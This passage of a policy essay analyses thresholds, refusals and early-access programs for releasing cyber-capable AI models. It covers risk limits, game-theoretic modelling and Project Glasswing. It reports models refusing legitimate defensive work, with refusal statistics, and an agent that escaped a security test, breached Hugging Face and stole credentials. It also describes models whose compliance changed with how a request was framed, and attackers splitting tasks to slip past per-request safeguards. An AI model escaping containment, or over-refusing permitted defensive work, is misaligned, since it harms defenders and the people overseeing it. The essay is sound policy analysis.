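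The most detailed numerical proposal is for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's expected extra harm per year with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from a California law. It estimates that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through the developer's servers. Restricted access would have to cut attackers' effective exposure to the model to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to reduce the harm to $1 billion.

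Most of the inputs are the researchers' assumptions, and the estimate scales with the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result for public access is above $1 billion across that range. Anterola and colleagues don't intend the calculation to decide releases. They propose adding extra safeguards when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network from start to finish, with enough successes to rule out a success rate of zero. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

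The reference level is a limit on total expected harm, and about 73 percent of the estimated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. In the running example, early access adds $1 billion of ordinary damage and $0.1 billion of expected loss from catastrophe, for a total of $1.1 billion. A developer who treated $1 billion as a firm limit would reject early access, almost entirely because of ordinary crime. This rule gives avoiding any added harm priority over benefits, so it is much stricter than a rule that gives priority only to avoiding catastrophe.

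### Tiny risks and near-identical models

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that lexical priority goes wrong when outcomes are uncertain. A rule that applies only when a terrible outcome is certain is irrelevant to almost every real decision, while one that applies whenever there is any chance of that outcome is absurdly demanding.

Strict priority lets even a tiny chance of catastrophe outweigh any benefit. Rejecting early access because of a 1-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe gives up $4 billion a year and implies that preventing the catastrophe is worth at least $4 quintillion, or more than 30,000 years of world output. The rule considers benefits only when the options have exactly the same probability of catastrophe, which almost never happens. Withholding the model also carries some risk, because someone could steal the weights, so a developer who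 followed the rule consistently might have to delete the model, whatever good it could do.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) disagrees with this criticism and argues that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance under risk. The obvious repair is a probability limit, which lets people disregard very small chances but treats similar cases on either side of it very differently. With a limit of 2 in 10,000, a developer may release a model that adds 1.9 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe but not one that adds 2.1, even if the second prevents $50 billion more harm and its expected loss from catastrophe is only $20 million higher.

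Speed limits have the same defect, and people accept it because a clear line is easier to enforce. The defect is more serious for AI because nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe closely enough to tell 1.9 from 2.1. A middle region like the British one reduces the problem. For example, a developer might have to adopt every reasonable safeguard and get a regulator's approval if the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, with release prohibited outright only above that range.

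### Ten small releases

Suppose ten developers each give defenders early access to a different model, and each release adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is

1 − 0.9999^10 ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, which is what general release adds on its own. Every one of the ten passes a limit of 1 in 5,000, yet general release fails.

Huemer identifies the same paradox in lexical theories generally, which can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Two releases that each add 1.5 in 10,000 to the probability of catastrophe pass separately but fail if a developer treats them as one. A developer can therefore get around the limit by splitting a release into parts.

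The ten releases are a better use of the risk than one general release because together they are worth $40 billion a year, if their benefits add up, and the general release is worth $6 billion. But someone who thinks a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe is unacceptable whatever the benefit can't defend the ten releases on those grounds.

Real risks are unlikely to be independent. If all ten models give the same attackers the same ability, the combined chance is less than the sum, but if attackers can combine the models' different strengths, it may be more. The Frontier Model Forum calls this accumulation "risk creep". Measuring every model against a fixed year would reveal it, but a careful company would then face restrictions because of risks its rivals had already created. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open-weight models well below the frontier. This is reasonable for each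 model, but checking models individually doesn't measure their combined risk.

A cumulative limit would solve the problem in principle. If all developers together may add a risk of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year, two early-access releases would use up the allowance. Sharing it equally among ten developers would give each 1 in 50,000, too little for any of them to offer early access on the terms in the example. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about scope, arguing that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three later replaced them, which is about the same total.

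Someone would have to divide the allowance, which would bring benefits back into the decision. Early access yields $4 billion of net ordinary benefit for each 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, compared with $0.6 billion for general release. A regulator trying to get the most benefit from a fixed allowance would therefore approve early access first. A single company can't run such a scheme because it can't control how much of the allowance its rivals use.

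Risk also accumulates over time. A model that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe each year adds about 1 in 1,000 over ten years, if nothing else changes. Developers can't recall open weights, so a yearly limit could permit a total risk that nobody would have approved at the start.

### Whether defense counts inside the limit

So far, the chance of catastrophe reflects only what attackers might do with the model. Defenders might also use the model to fix flaws that would otherwise lead to the same catastrophe. The invented figures below show changes in the yearly chance of catastrophe, in units of 1 in 10,000.

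| Release option | Added by attackers | Removed by defenders | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defenders first | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| General release with safeguards | 10 | 9 | +1 |

Counting the fixes changes the choice under both versions of the rule.

| Rule | Fixes not counted | Fixes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Withhold | Defenders first |
| Limit of 2 in 10,000 | Defenders first | General release |

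Leaving the fixes out is hard to justify under strict priority. Someone who cares most about avoiding the catastrophe should care how likely it is overall, and withholding leaves it more likely than early access does. Counting the fixes doesn't make the rule compensatory, because they count only insofar as they lower the chance of the catastrophe itself. Preventing any amount of ordinary theft still can't make up for a higher chance of catastrophe.

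With the limit, all three options pass once the fixes count, and netting then favors general release by 5.9 to 4.2. The developer would then choose an option that makes the catastrophe more likely over one that makes it less likely, because reductions beyond what the limit requires don't count. Ziosi and colleagues describe a stricter principle from risk-management standards, "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk is acceptable if equal or greater reductions have been achieved elsewhere. Early access passes this test because it removes 3 and adds 1, while general release fails because it removes 9 and adds 10.

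"Elsewhere" still has to be defined, because a defensive gain in one area may not reduce the risk in another. Fixing flaws in a power grid doesn't protect against a pandemic, and reducing phishing losses doesn't make a blackout less likely. Anterola and colleagues set defensive uplift at zero in their main estimate, then tested what happens if defense cancels part of the harm from low-skilled attacks. Canceling 75 percent of that harm lowers total harm from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion a year. Canceling all of it still leaves $18.25 billion from more skilled attackers, and defenders would have to prevent about 95 percent of that to bring the total down to $1 billion.

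The credit is also less certain because defenders may benefit months later than attackers. If only a third of the fixes take effect in the first year, general release adds 7 in 10,000 that year and exceeds the limit.

Developers also have a reason to exaggerate the credit. General release meets a limit of 2 in 10,000 only if at least 89 percent of the estimated reduction is real, since 10 − 0.89 × 9 is about 2. Early access meets the limit even if none of the estimated reduction is real.

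## Setting a separate threshold for each side

A developer can set a ceiling on added harm and a floor on defensive benefit, and require a release to meet both. A good result on one side then can't make up for a failure on the other. A developer that puts avoiding catastrophe first instead limits its probability, then uses benefits to choose among the options under that limit.

Suppose the developer in the running example will approve a release only if it adds at most $2 billion of ordinary damage a year, adds at most a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and prevents at least $3 billion of harm a year.

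| Test | Threshold | Defenders first | General release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage added ($ billion) | At most 2 | 1 (pass) | 6 (fail) |
| Added yearly chance of catastrophe | At most 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 (pass) | 1 in 1,000 (fail) |
| Harm prevented ($ billion) | At least 3 | 5 (pass) | 12 (pass) |

Early access for defenders passes all three tests, and general release fails two of them. Withholding is the fallback if no release passes.

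If general release prevented $50 billion of harm instead of $12 billion, its expected net benefit would be 50 − 6 − 1 = $43 billion a year, eleven times that of early access. It would still fail, because once the developer is confident that a release prevents more than $3 billion of harm, a higher estimate of the harm prevented makes no difference.

A probability limit of 1 in 5,000 would also rule out that release, but the two rules give different results for others. For example, a release might prevent $50 billion of harm, add $2.5 billion of ordinary damage and carry the same 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe as early access. It would meet the limit under lexical priority and then win easily with a score of 47.4, but it would fail under separate thresholds because of half a billion dollars of ordinary crime.

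The rules also differ when several options pass. Suppose a wider early-access program would prevent $8 billion of harm, add $1.9 billion of ordinary damage and carry a 1.5-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. Lexical priority favors it over the original program because its expected net benefit is $5.95 billion rather than $3.9 billion. Separate thresholds permit both programs without ranking them, so the developer needs another rule to choose between them and could pick the more profitable one.

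The floor can reject releases that netting would approve. If early access prevented only $2.5 billion of harm, it would score 1.4 under netting but fall below the floor. The argument for a floor is that outsiders bear much of the added harm, and a small expected surplus, which may be just an estimation error, is a poor reason to expose them to it. Taken literally, though, the floor would also forbid releasing a translation program that neither helps attackers nor prevents attacks. A sensible version would apply only to models that add significant harm.

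### Ceilings without a floor

Most thresholds for AI cover only the offensive side. The Frontier Model Forum lists the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. All of these thresholds describe harmful things a model could do or help people do, and none requires a minimum defensive benefit. The Forum says that some company frameworks also mention the effect on defenders, but it leaves acceptable tradeoffs to future work involving policymakers and security experts.

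In the running example, dropping the floor changes nothing, because both kinds of release prevent more than $3 billion of harm. The table shows some variations, in billions of dollars a year. The early-access releases all carry a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, and the general release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance.

| Release | Harm prevented | Ordinary damage | Expected net benefit | Ceilings only | Ceilings and floor |
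|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access, as before | 5 | 1 | 3.9 | Pass | Pass |
| Early access, with slow patching | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 | Pass | Fail |
| Early access that few defenders use | 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | Pass | Fail |
| General release that prevents more harm | 50 | 6 | 43 | Fail | Fail |

With ceilings alone, the developer approves early access that few defenders use, even though this does more harm than good. It also rejects the release with by far the largest net benefit. Adding the floor corrects the first mistake but not the second.

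The one-sided form is much easier to apply, which probably helps explain why it is common. Developers can test a model's offensive abilities before release, while most evidence about prevented harm comes later, if at all. Suppose early access is estimated to prevent $5 ± 2.5 billion of harm, the same proportional error as in the estimate for general release. The true figure then has a 21 percent chance of being below the floor. A regulator who wanted to be 95 percent sure that the release met the floor would reject it unless the error shrank, or the best estimate rose to about $7.1 billion with the error still at $2.5 billion.

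### Evidence of safety and effectiveness for drugs

The FDA, the American drug regulator, must find a new drug both safe and effective for its intended use before approving it. The eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, lists separate grounds for refusing approval, including test results that don't show the drug to be safe under the conditions on its label and a lack of substantial evidence that it works. A company therefore can't make up for missing safety tests by proving that its drug works.

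The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) covers how the agency then weighs the two sides against each other. According to a summary by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency may accept greater risk when a drug treats a serious disease with unmet needs. A side effect that would rule out a headache pill may therefore be acceptable in a cancer drug.

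So drug approval is a precedent for requiring separate evidence of harm and benefit, but not for forbidding tradeoffs between them. A regulator who treated AI models like drugs could ask for both kinds of evidence and still approve the general release that prevents $50 billion of harm. The comparison is also imperfect because a patient who risks a drug's side effects is usually the person the drug is meant to help, whereas a clinic that attackers break into with a new model may never have used that model.

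### Reasons to keep the two sides apart

A developer who sets separate thresholds doesn't need to measure harm and benefit in the same unit. It could state the ceiling on harm in deaths or successful break-ins, and the floor on benefit in serious flaws fixed before attackers exploit them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI risks range from economic losses to violations of privacy, which may seem impossible to add together. They also say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, which is what happens when each risk has its own ceiling.

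Thresholds can be applied without a common unit, but choosing them well probably requires one, because otherwise nobody can check that they make sense together. In the running example, a release that barely passes all three tests has an expected net benefit of 3 − 2 − 0.2 = $0.8 billion a year, where 0.2 is the expected loss from a 1-in-5,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. If the floor were 1 instead of 3, a release could pass with an expected net harm of $1.2 billion a year. A regulator who set the ceiling in deaths and the floor in patched flaws couldn't notice this without converting both to a common unit.

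A stronger reason to separate the thresholds is that optimistic claims about defense then can't justify a dangerous release. With a 1-in-100 yearly chance of catastrophe, general release scores −4 under netting. The developer could get it approved by raising its estimate of prevented harm from $12 billion to $17 billion, a change within the margin of error. Under separate thresholds, raising that estimate would not get the release approved. The developer might still exaggerate a benefit that fell just short of the floor, or understate the harm, as it might under any limit.

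Separate thresholds also let an auditor challenge one judgment without reopening the other. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to individual requests, such as a user asking a model to scan some code for flaws. Security experts rate the harm a request could do in an attacker's hands on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic, and separately rate its defensive benefit on a four-level scale from negligible to essential. They ignore the user's stated purpose because attackers can lie about it. The responses of three leading models did depend on stated purpose. The models refused to search a company's cloud storage for passwords and delete the logs when the request had one introduction, but complied when it had another.

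One of the example policies applies the two-sided rule to individual requests, allowing one only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse a request for all the ways to make a script run automatically when someone logs into a Windows computer, although a systems administrator might have an ordinary reason to ask. The experts rated this request's offensive risk as low and thought legitimate users would make it fairly often, but they rated its defensive benefit as negligible.

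A company that wants to simulate an attack on its own network could have the opposite problem. If the experts rated the offensive risk as medium, the policy would block the request no matter how many weaknesses the exercise might reveal. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary from the security firm where most of the team worked, acknowledges that a policy this strict would probably block many useful defensive requests. Linder and colleagues also describe more flexible policies that consider how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much expertise the task needs and how often legitimate users make such requests.

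Separate ratings make disagreements easier to locate but don't settle them. The experts disagreed, for example, about how much skill it takes to extract data from a particular Windows password file. An attacker can also split a job into requests that each pass on their own, as happened in the 2025 espionage campaign GTG-1002. A ceiling on single requests misses this because it applies to each request separately, just as a limit on single releases misses the combined risk of ten small ones.

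### The defensive value that refusals cost

A developer whose release exceeds a ceiling can change the release until it passes. In the running example, limiting the number of users would not be enough. If harm, benefit and the chance of catastrophe all fell in proportion to the number of users, general release could keep at most a fifth of its users to meet the catastrophe ceiling, but would need at least a quarter to meet the benefit floor. The developer therefore needs safeguards that hinder attackers more than they hinder defenders. Suppose it can choose between two sets of safeguards, with amounts again in billions of dollars a year.

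| Safeguards | Ordinary damage | Chance of catastrophe | Harm prevented | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse any request on a sensitive topic | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Refuse according to what the answer would enable | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 9 | 6.8 |

Both versions pass every test, so the rule gives the developer no reason to prefer the one that prevents $5 billion more harm. With a ceiling alone, even safeguards that left defenders with no benefit would pass. The developer has some reason to avoid over-refusing, because customers who get too many refusals may leave, but a lost subscription costs it far less than a successful attack costs the customer. Commey recommends that release reviews measure how much misuse the safeguards deter separately from how much they obstruct legitimate work.

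Responders to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face met this obstruction when commercial models refused to analyze the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Its action log contained more than 17,000 events. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the analysis.

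The responders instead ran GLM 5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running it locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company's systems.

In this incident, refusals obstructed the defenders but not the attacking agent, which was running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test and gone looking for its answers. fdaudens notes in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability* that OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full abilities.

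Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. That seems fair, since one incident can't show how many attacks the same safeguards prevented elsewhere. But a review that counted only help given to attackers would leave out how the refusals hindered Hugging Face, and might even count them as successes.

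Researchers can measure how often models refuse legitimate defensive work by giving them requests from real defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests that student teams had written while defending live systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of them, counting evasive or deliberately vague answers as refusals. The rate was 44 percent for requests about making systems more secure and 34 percent for those about analyzing malicious software. Saying that the work was authorized seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorization, and 13.7 percent of the same requests after the researchers rewrote them without it.

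These rates are probably a poor guide to current models. For instance, the older models refused none of the requests to analyze logs, but newer models failed Hugging Face on that task.

A more recent test measured the other side. In September 2026, the AI data company Scale gave six models 1,849 prompts that people had written to elicit help with cyberattacks. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave violating answers to 44 percent of the prompts. All the closed models were below 16 percent, and the best two were below 1 percent.

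Every prompt behind those figures was an attempt at misuse, so a model that refused everything would score zero. The figures therefore don't show whether the two best models, which scored below 1 percent, can tell attackers from defenders or are just reluctant to discuss security. Oathout and colleagues treat refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. They argue that most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders, and that an attacker who is refused can turn to a more permissive model. As part of their method, they write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

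A release review could use both kinds of test, with one maximum for the share of misuse attempts that succeed and another for the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses. Passing the second test would not prove that a release prevents $3 billion of harm a year, since a model can answer every question and still give defenders little help. But a developer can check before release whether a model meets a limit on refusals, which it can't do for a floor in dollars.

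## Giving defenders access first

Unlike refusals, which separate attackers from defenders by what they ask a model to do, early access separates them by when they get the model. In the running example, early access is permanent, but a developer can also make it the first stage of a general release. If defenders use that stage to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, the general release does less damage.

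### How the first stage changes the second

Suppose the developer gives defenders six months of early access and then makes a general release with safeguards. The table shows totals over two years, in billions of dollars. In the third row, fixes made during the first six months reduce the ordinary damage caused by general release from $6 billion to $4 billion a year, and its yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. In the last row, the fixes don't make the later release any safer.

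| Plan | Net benefit before catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release at once | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Defenders first for two years | 8 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Defenders first, then a safer general release | 14 | 0.35 | 13.65 |
| Defenders first, then an equally dangerous general release | 11 | 1.55 | 9.45 |

If only the one-year options are available, an official who subtracts harm from benefit chooses general release, and one who multiplies catastrophic losses by 30 chooses early access. Both would choose the plan in the third row if it were added, because it ranks first for any multiplier from 1 to 40. The plan also meets a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the yearly chance of catastrophe. However, its second stage adds $4 billion of ordinary damage a year, which exceeds the $2 billion ceiling in the previous section. A developer who gives strict priority to avoiding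 catastrophe would also reject the plan and withhold the model.

Under netting, six months of early access instead of general release gives up only $0.55 billion. Fixes made in that time have to improve the later release by only about $0.37 billion a year to make up the loss by the end of the second year. If the fixes don't improve it, immediate release scores higher, and the later release breaks the probability limit. The argument for a staged release therefore depends on how much defenders fix while attackers lack a comparable model.

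### A race over the same flaws

*The Oracle's Gambit* models this as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by choosing a window, which is the number of weekly rounds in which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero is a public release. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model for all 48 rounds.

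The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws in the same software. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users install the patch on 11 percent of machines each round, so full protection takes another nine weeks. This rate comes from industry data on how long software companies need to fix known flaws. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also compare the patched program with the old one to locate the flaw.

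Each side attempts one action per round. The chance of success depends on which model it has.

| Action | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a published patch into an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

An attacker with a working exploit can use it in every remaining round. Each use does one unit of damage, multiplied by the share of machines still unpatched.

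Backward induction finds the value of this race by starting from the end. Suppose that no patch can ship in time and that an attacker with Mythos Preview has found the flaw but has no exploit yet. With one round left, the attacker can't do any damage. With two rounds left, there is a 26 percent chance of writing the exploit and then using it once, so the position is worth 0.26 to the attacker. With three rounds left, success now allows two attacks, and failure leads to the two-round position:

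0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.71

An attacker with Opus 4.6 would expect only 0.40 in the same position. The full calculation finds strategies that neither side could improve on alone for every combination of the two sides' progress. Because the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss, the game has a single value.

The laboratory repeats this calculation for every possible window. Its payoff is the defender's welfare minus 0.05 for each round in which attackers lack the new model. Welfare is negative because it consists only of the damage and a small penalty for each defensive action.

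### Equal access and unequal access

When both sides always had the same model, better models barely helped the defender. Across five models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, welfare rose from −13.79 to −13.22, while attack frequency also rose, from 0.27 to 0.34.

*The Oracle's Gambit* attributes this to the defender having more steps to complete, so the attacker is ready first. This explanation can be checked using the success rates. A step with success probability p takes 1/p rounds on average, so adding up 1/p for each side's steps gives the average number of rounds that side needs for one flaw, ignoring the attacker's shortcut through published patches.

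| Model that both sides use | Rounds until the attacker has an exploit | Rounds until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

With the two oldest models, the defender is faster on average despite having more steps. The attacker becomes faster starting with Opus 4.5, because exploit writing improves proportionally more than patching over the series. The estimated chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.26, while the chance of writing a patch rises about three and a half times, from 0.09 to 0.31. The flat welfare comes partly from these estimates, so models that improved faster at patching could give a different result.

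When the attacker has only Opus 4.6 and the defender has Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 11.7 rounds on average and the defender needs 10.2. In the full game, this gap raised welfare from −13.22 to −9.47 and lowered attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.26. Much of the damage remained because machines stay exposed until users install the patch.

For the release of Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 rounds, or 168 days, when the software had two flaws. This raised welfare by 3.48 compared with public release, at a delay cost of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. With one flaw, the best window was 12 rounds. A second flaw therefore doubles the recommended time, and Mythos Preview found far more than two. The researchers say that the calibration doesn't give a precise duration.

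They also redrew the success rates 150 times for each of the four upgrades in the series, using one flaw. Giving defenders some early access was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, and the share was highest for the upgrade to Mythos Preview.

The success rates behind these percentages come from GPT-5.1, which played a panel of five invented experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The redraws vary each rate only by about as much as the five estimates differed, and all five may share the model's mistakes. The percentages are therefore not the probability that early access is the right policy.

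The game's rules also affect its results. Both sides see each other's progress perfectly, so the defender can work first on whichever flaw the attacker is closest to exploiting, which real defenders can't do. The attacker cares only about doing damage and loses nothing by attacking, so the game overstates the harm. A single defender represents everyone who needs protection, so the game doesn't account for hospitals or small companies that have to wait outside the program.

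The most important assumption for the length of the window is that attackers have no other source of the new capability. In the game, they can't steal the model, share a partner's account or download a rival developer's weights. If they can do any of these in practice, the defenders' head start may end long before the official window does.

### Deploying a fix before attackers catch up

Commey's model, which allows attackers to find substitutes, includes a formula for how often a window achieves its purpose. Proposition 5 gives the chance that selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders finish at a constant rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a constant rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, then

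chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders finish before attackers do, given unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

At Commey's baseline values, defenders take 0.4 years on average (μ = 2.5), attackers take about 1.05 years (λ = 0.95), and the best window lasts 1.72 years. This gives defenders about a 0.72 chance of a head start. In a less favorable case, defenders take two years on average, attackers take three months, and the window lasts one year. The defenders' chance falls to 0.11, and an endless window would barely raise it, to 1 in 9.

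Lengthening the early-access window therefore helps very little when attackers are much faster than defenders. Commey recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, and helping organizations that couldn't otherwise deploy the fixes. Under that approach, a developer would check each month what partners had fixed, rather than infer their progress from how long they had had access.

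The formula describes one typical deployment, so it doesn't measure how much of the world's software the selected defenders cover. A 72 percent chance of protecting a tenth of the exposed systems may be worth less than a 40 percent chance of protecting most of them. Commey also assumes that the fixes work, but Heldt and colleagues found in their experiments that a second exploit could get past many fixes.

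### How long open models take to catch up

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) reports that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. This is the best public measurement of how soon attackers might have a substitute.

The estimate is based mainly on tests of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

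The 168-day window is about five and a half months, in the middle of AISI's range. If a free substitute arrived after four months, the last six weeks or so of the window would no longer hold back anyone able to run the substitute, but would still keep the closed model from defenders outside the program. If the substitute took seven months, the head start would last the whole window.

Commey's formula shows how much this matters. The last two probabilities below use the window length from *The Oracle's Gambit*, and the final one also replaces Commey's rate for attackers with the middle of AISI's range.

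| Average time defenders need | Average time attackers need | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 20.6 months | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 5.5 months | 58% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 5.5 months | 47% |

At a constant rate, some attackers catch up in the first few weeks. If they all had to wait exactly five and a half months for a rival's release, the last figure would be 68 percent instead of 47.

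AISI measures the lag by comparing the release dates of models with similar test scores, but an attacker may steal a model earlier or need extra months to learn to use an open one. AISI also estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with the open model.

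None of the open models that AISI tested matched the much larger jump made by Mythos Preview. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who writes about open models, argues that the newer GLM-5.3 is the first open-weight model to reach that level. Its weights had been public for more than a month when he first made this argument in early autumn, which puts the lag at roughly five months.

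### Project Glasswing and the Firefox fixes

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for Claude Mythos Preview, is the largest test of this approach so far. It started in April 2026 with 50 organizations and later grew to 200, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its early access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release. This was roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that early access led to real repairs and not just to test scores.

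The value of those repairs is much less clear, because nobody knows what share of the Firefox flaws attackers would have found and used. At the invented rates used earlier, with attackers exploiting 2 percent of unfixed flaws, 244 fixes prevent about $88 million of harm. If attackers exploited 10 percent, the fixes would prevent $439 million. Early access in the running example prevents $5 billion of harm a year, and matching that would take almost 14,000 fixes at the 2 percent rate.

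Later discoveries make the calculation harder. In an experiment Lambert describes, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

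So the 271 fixes did not come close to using up the flaws that AI can find. If many remain, an attacker who loses one may use another, and each fix prevents less harm than the formula implies. If few remain, the next fixes could prevent much more harm. The number of fixes isn't enough to tell which is the case.

Some partners' fixes also protect many people outside the program. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, every user who installs the update is safer, while a bank that fixes a mistake in its own payment system protects only itself and its customers. Choosing partners who maintain widely used software therefore partly answers the complaint that early access helps only a few organizations.

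### General release of a weaker version

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards intended to block its most advanced abilities to find vulnerabilities. It soon halted the rollout of both models because a federal order barred foreign nationals from using them.

Fable 5 came out about two months after Project Glasswing started, but its release didn't end the head start as *The Oracle's Gambit* uses the term. In its game, attackers get the full new model when the head start ends, whereas Fable 5's strongest offensive abilities were supposed to stay blocked. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, the head start ended about five months after it began, when another company published that model's weights on a date Anthropic didn't choose and couldn't have postponed.

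The same safeguards may also have limited outside defenders. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models that refused to analyze its July break-in, but Fortune reported that Fable was among them. A company outside Project Glasswing could have access to a powerful model and still not get all the help it needed, whereas in the game the single defender has everything from the first day.

### OpenAI's trusted access

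OpenAI made a similar arrangement, selecting users as well as companies. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a program that uses identity and trust to decide who can use a model for riskier security work. Everyone else could still use the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but automated monitors might interrupt their legitimate work. Security teams that needed more capable or more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only program. OpenAI also committed $10 million in free use for defenders.

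A request to find vulnerabilities in some code reads the same whether it comes from the code's owner or from a thief, so the text alone isn't enough to decide which requests to refuse. Giving defenders access first tries to solve this problem by checking who is asking. How much harm the release adds then depends on how well those checks work and on whether attackers can take over an approved account.

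The program grew with each new model:

- In May, OpenAI began a limited preview of a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, as OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes.
- In August, it divided its Daybreak security program into two tiers, Blue and Red, and offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.
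- In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, with plans to extend access to the whole tier.

Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-6 Cyber because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. The restrictions are understandable given the model's abilities. In one test, it wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated its cyber abilities "Critical", one level above the previous model.

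OpenAI has also argued against restricting such models to a small circle of approved partners. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* summarizes OpenAI's alternative as equipping trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt, while keeping safeguards and oversight. The two positions are compatible if the restriction is temporary. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as a "defender's window" before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. On that view, each month a hospital waits for approval leaves it less time to prepare.

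None of these releases provides a clean comparison between early access and general release. The models differed in ability, the safeguards changed, and the selected organizations were probably better than average at finding and fixing flaws. If their losses were lower than other companies', that alone wouldn't prove that the model was responsible.

### The case for wide access

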